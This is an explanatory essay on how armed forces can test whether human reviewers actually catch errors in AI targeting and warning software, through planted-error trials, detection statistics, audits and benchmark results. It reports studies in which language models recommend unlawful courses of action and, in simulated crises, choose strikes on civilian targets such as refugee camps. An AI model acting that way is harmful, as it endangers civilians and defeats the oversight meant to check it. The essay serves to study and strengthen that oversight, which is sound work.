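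AI could help to rule out known causes of false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds. It would be less reliable at recognising an attack, since nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on, and developers would have to use simulations and test launches. A generated summary for a president with a few minutes to decide could also omit the one radar station that detected nothing. The briefing should therefore always list which independent sensors have confirmed the warning, which have not, and which could not yet have detected a missile.

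At least two people must act together to launch US missiles, but the launch officers check that the order is authentic, not whether an attack is under way. The president alone has the authority to give the order. A government that wanted a second judgement on the warning would have to add it before the order is given, and the consultation would use up some of the few minutes available.

Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed is more practical. Leaders can move to a safer place or send up bombers and call them back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A state with submarines that would survive a first strike can also wait until it knows whether an apparent attack is real, which gives its leaders more time than any software improvement could. Some planners still want the option to launch on warning, because they fear that an attack would destroy their land-based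 missiles or cut leaders off from their forces.

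## Testing whether oversight works

Caps on nominations, separate reviewers and regular breaks may all help officers catch mistakes, but a headquarters can find out how much they help only by testing its own staff on its own system. Testing the software alone is not enough, because a program that is wrong 5% of the time is fairly safe if reviewers notice nearly all of its errors, but dangerous if it makes the kind they overlook. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Reviewers also need to be tested while using the software, because people judge differently once they have a machine's answer in front of them.

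The form of the software's answer can affect how accurate people are. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which software gave people a shortlist that had a known probability of containing the right answer. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the shortlist. Testing the software alone would not have shown this improvement.

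### Checklists and empirical tests

Civilian regulators have a similar problem. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking this. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers counted how many bad outputs they noticed and checked whether they overrode the right ones.

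A checklist is cheap and will reveal a missing stop button, but an officer with half a minute per nomination and no access to the underlying data could easily pass it. Langer and colleagues warn that relying on a checklist risks assuming that oversight is effective without ensuring it. Empirical tests are expensive and require people who know how to run user studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. As one compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. That seems reasonable for software that sorts job applications, but in a targeting cell the main question is how many wrong nominations the staff catch, and a checklist never answers it.

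Some of this civilian research does not transfer to war. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 includes a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state", but a ship under missile attack has no such state. Targeting staff may never learn who was in a building, whereas a bank eventually finds out which borrowers repaid their loans. Civilian overseers also seldom face an enemy who studies their mistakes and builds decoys to exploit them.

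The objection about cost is weaker for armed forces, because they already run exercises with whole staffs and could add wrong nominations to them. A small company would have to set up a study from nothing.

### A trial with planted errors

In a planted-error trial, testers mix nominations they know to be wrong in with correct ones and record what the reviewers do. Airports already use this method. Software adds images of guns and knives to X-ray pictures of real bags, and the screener learns at once whether they missed one. A targeting staff should run these trials in an exercise, because a planted nomination that reviewers missed during a real operation could lead to a strike.

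The planted errors should resemble the ones that cause harm. Testers could include a barracks that has become a school, three reports that all come from one phone call, or an AI summary that omits the only sign of civilian use. Neither the reviewers nor their supervisors should know which cases contain the errors.

Nominations should arrive in bursts, at the rate the headquarters expects in war, and reviewers should work full shifts, including nights. In some sessions, testers should delay the satellite images or cut the link to a drone. CNAS wants test-safety policies to reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew on board. Such policies could make it easier to cut the link to a real drone in flight.

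The choice of test participants matters as much as the test conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to assess training with representative personnel, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. A hand-picked crew starting its first day would probably catch more errors than an ordinary crew working its third night.

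A trial also needs a comparison group that assesses the same sites from the same intelligence without the AI's recommendations. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors with the AI and 90% without it, the AI is making them less careful, though it may still be worth using if it lets them examine three times as many sites. Testers should assign teams to the two conditions at random, or have each team assess half the sites with the AI and half without it, so that differences in skill cancel out. They should also work out what would have happened if nobody had reviewed the AI's output. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues also proposes comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight.

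### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Planted errors rejected ÷ planted errors shown | Reviewers who reject everything score 100% |
| Correct advice rejected | Correct nominations rejected ÷ correct nominations shown | Reviewers who approve everything score 0% |
| Time to intervene | From the moment an error is visible until the system stops | An average leaves out the errors that nobody stopped |
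| Performance late in a shift | The other measures in the last two hours, compared with the first two | The late cases may be harder or easier |

The average time to intervene can mislead because it leaves out the errors operators never stop. If operators stop 60 of 100 mistaken engagements after an average of 12 seconds and never notice the other 40, the 12-second average makes oversight look much better than it is. If operators have 30 seconds to veto an engagement, it is more useful to report how many of the 100 they stopped within that time.

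The first two measures are most useful together. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with radar operators, combines them into one number for how well a person distinguishes wrong cases from correct ones:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors and reject 5% of correct nominations have a d′ of 2.5. Suppose they catch only 60% of errors late in the shift. If they reject 1% of correct nominations, d′ is 2.6, so they can still recognise errors about as well as before but have become more reluctant to refuse. A reminder from the commander that refusals are welcome might be enough. If they still reject 5%, d′ has fallen to 1.9, so they have become worse at recognising errors and probably need rest.

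### Why an override rate is ambiguous

A headquarters can calculate the override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers reject, from its existing logs without running a trial. However, this rate counts rejections of wrong advice and rejections of correct advice together. In the invented examples below, three staffs each reject 50 of 1,000 nominations.

| | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers | Reviewers who reject at random |
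|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 18 | 40 | 5 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 32 | 10 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong nominations approved | 2 | 160 | 95 |

A commander who saw only the 5% rejection rate could not tell these staffs apart. Setting a target for the rate would make it even less useful, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting a few nominations at random.

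A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If it falls from 5% to 1% in the week after a new shift pattern begins, somebody should find out why, because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

### How many planted errors are enough

A perfect score in a small trial is weak evidence. If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, and each error is an independent test, the chance that they miss none of *n* planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. A staff that misses one error in twenty would still have about a one in five chance of a perfect score on 30. The highest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is:

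1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Planted errors, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

To show that its miss rate is below 1%, a staff has to catch about 300 planted errors without missing any. If it misses one, the test needs about 470 planted errors in total. Most staffs will miss far more than 1%, and small trials are imprecise for them too. If reviewers miss 9 of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

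Tests must also vary the errors and the people. Three hundred outdated addresses would show only how well reviewers notice outdated addresses, and a trial with three officers would reveal little about the rest of the staff.

Planting enough errors also conflicts with keeping them as rare as they are in practice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A trial in which a third of the nominations are wrong will therefore probably make reviewers look better than they are. But if only 2% are wrong, testers need 15,000 nominations to include 300 errors, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours. A headquarters could use short trials with many errors to compare displays or shift patterns, and spread a longer trial with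 rare errors over a year of exercises.

### Tests of the model alone

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models follow the law of war, using 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 with the countries' names removed. Military law experts wrote detailed scoring rules, and three AI models applied them to each course of action the tested models recommended. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored lowest at 31.0%. Its score fell to 7.5% when Li and colleagues compressed it to a quarter of its original numerical precision. Testers should therefore evaluate the exact version that forces will use.

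The three AI judges were also among the nine models tested, and they ranked first, second and fourth for compliance. Those rankings may be accurate, and the experts' rules left less room for favouritism, but judges from outside the group would have made the scores more convincing.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three older models act as national governments in a simulated crisis, with 30 runs per model. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The models chose from a fixed list of 30 actions, of which 15 were strikes and five were strikes on plainly civilian targets such as a refugee camp. Drinkall acknowledges that such a list may have encouraged aggression. The sample is also small, so a model that attacked no civilians in 30 runs could still do so in almost 10% of a longer series.

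Neither study included human reviewers, so the results measure the quality of the advice, not of the oversight. A model with a better benchmark score is not necessarily safer when combined with human reviewers. Suppose one model gives unlawful advice in 8 of 100 cases, and its reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 20% of these. About six unlawful recommendations get through. If another model gives unlawful advice in 21 of 100 cases but its reviewers are wary and catch 80% of them, about four get through.

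Benchmarks can still help testers plan a trial. Li and colleagues found that disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%, so testers could plant errors of both kinds. In Drinkall's simulations, the expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from about 17 in the early turns to 28 in the late ones. If long sessions have a similar effect on real planning software, its advice could be worst when the reviewers are most tired, and testers would miss this in a one-hour trial.

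### What the Pentagon's testers have published

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives fairly detailed guidance on testing people and AI together. Operational testers must evaluate how a model interacts with the human-machine team and the rest of the system. They must withhold one set of test data from the developers and allow for erroneous inputs in it, and testing must continue after forces start to use the system. These requirements would suit a planted-error trial. But the manual does not apply to generative AI, such as a language model that summarises intelligence or drafts plans, because the department considered its test procedures for that technology too immature.

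In the February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends measuring whether personnel rely on a system as much as its performance justifies, whether they can understand its information during spikes in workload, and how well they know its limits. Some other concepts, including the effect of an AI's explanations, have no ready-made measures. In its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), the department describes its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

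*Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's operational testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies, including AI. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered their office, DOT&E, to cut its staff by about half.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers equipment of all kinds, from trucks to missiles. The office judged the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, proportions similar to those of the previous nine years. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, it lacked enough data for a full assessment. Some forces had received systems before any operational test, and some tests used versions that differed from the ones in service. These findings are a reason not to assume that a system in service has been thoroughly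 tested with its crew, though they do not measure oversight of AI.

DOT&E considers it more important than ever to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do it. But a survey of how tired a crew felt can't show how many errors they missed. The airline pilots who remembered instrument readings that had never appeared would have given wrong answers to a survey without knowing it.

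### Audits, inquiries and retesting

Trials are occasional, so a headquarters also needs to check its everyday work. An auditor can draw a random sample of approved nominations from the logs and give them to a new reviewer, preferably with evidence that the first reviewer did not have. The sample has to be random because complaints and news reports reveal only the most visible mistakes. As in a trial, finding no errors in 30 approvals is only weak evidence that errors are rare. The auditor can also search the logs for approvals that were too quick to be real checks, such as one given four seconds after the officer opened the folder.

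Incident inquiries reveal kinds of error that testers might not have thought of. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, testers could plant a site whose correction is stored in a system that isn't connected to the targeting database.

Test results also go out of date. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that a system's performance can drift after software updates or when conditions in the field change. It recommends deciding in advance which thresholds will trigger intervention. It also suggests evaluating personnel again after a system enters service, because they often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks.

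A more accurate AI can make the human-AI team perform worse. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019), people learned when they could trust an AI's advice. Some updates made the AI more accurate overall but introduced errors where it had previously been reliable, and the team's performance fell. A targeting officer who has learned that the software confuses vans with military lorries may not notice that the updated version confuses clinics with command posts.

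Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat tests after updates or changes of staff. Frequent full trials would be difficult because testers need about 200 planted errors before an update and 200 after it to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. If the supplier updates the software every month, a headquarters could test the software without reviewers on a fixed set of past failures after each update. It could repeat the full trial, with new cases, when the model or the display changes substantially or when many of the reviewers have moved to other jobs.

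### What secrecy hides

Armed forces have good reason to keep the details of these trials secret, because an enemy who knew which decoys had fooled the reviewers would build more of them. But outsiders then cannot check whether the planted errors were realistic, whether the crew was tired, or whether the testers repeated a failed trial until somebody passed. A government can announce that it has tested a system and publish nothing else, as it can with legal reviews of weapons.

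Test results sometimes become public through leaks. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government had not published that result, and passengers had no other way of knowing how often the screening failed.

Armed forces could publish some information without helping an enemy, such as the number of planted errors, the length of the shifts and how they selected the crew. Security-cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command could examine the cases themselves. Outsiders need at least the number of planted errors to judge an announcement that reviewers caught every one. If there were only ten, the reviewers' true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.
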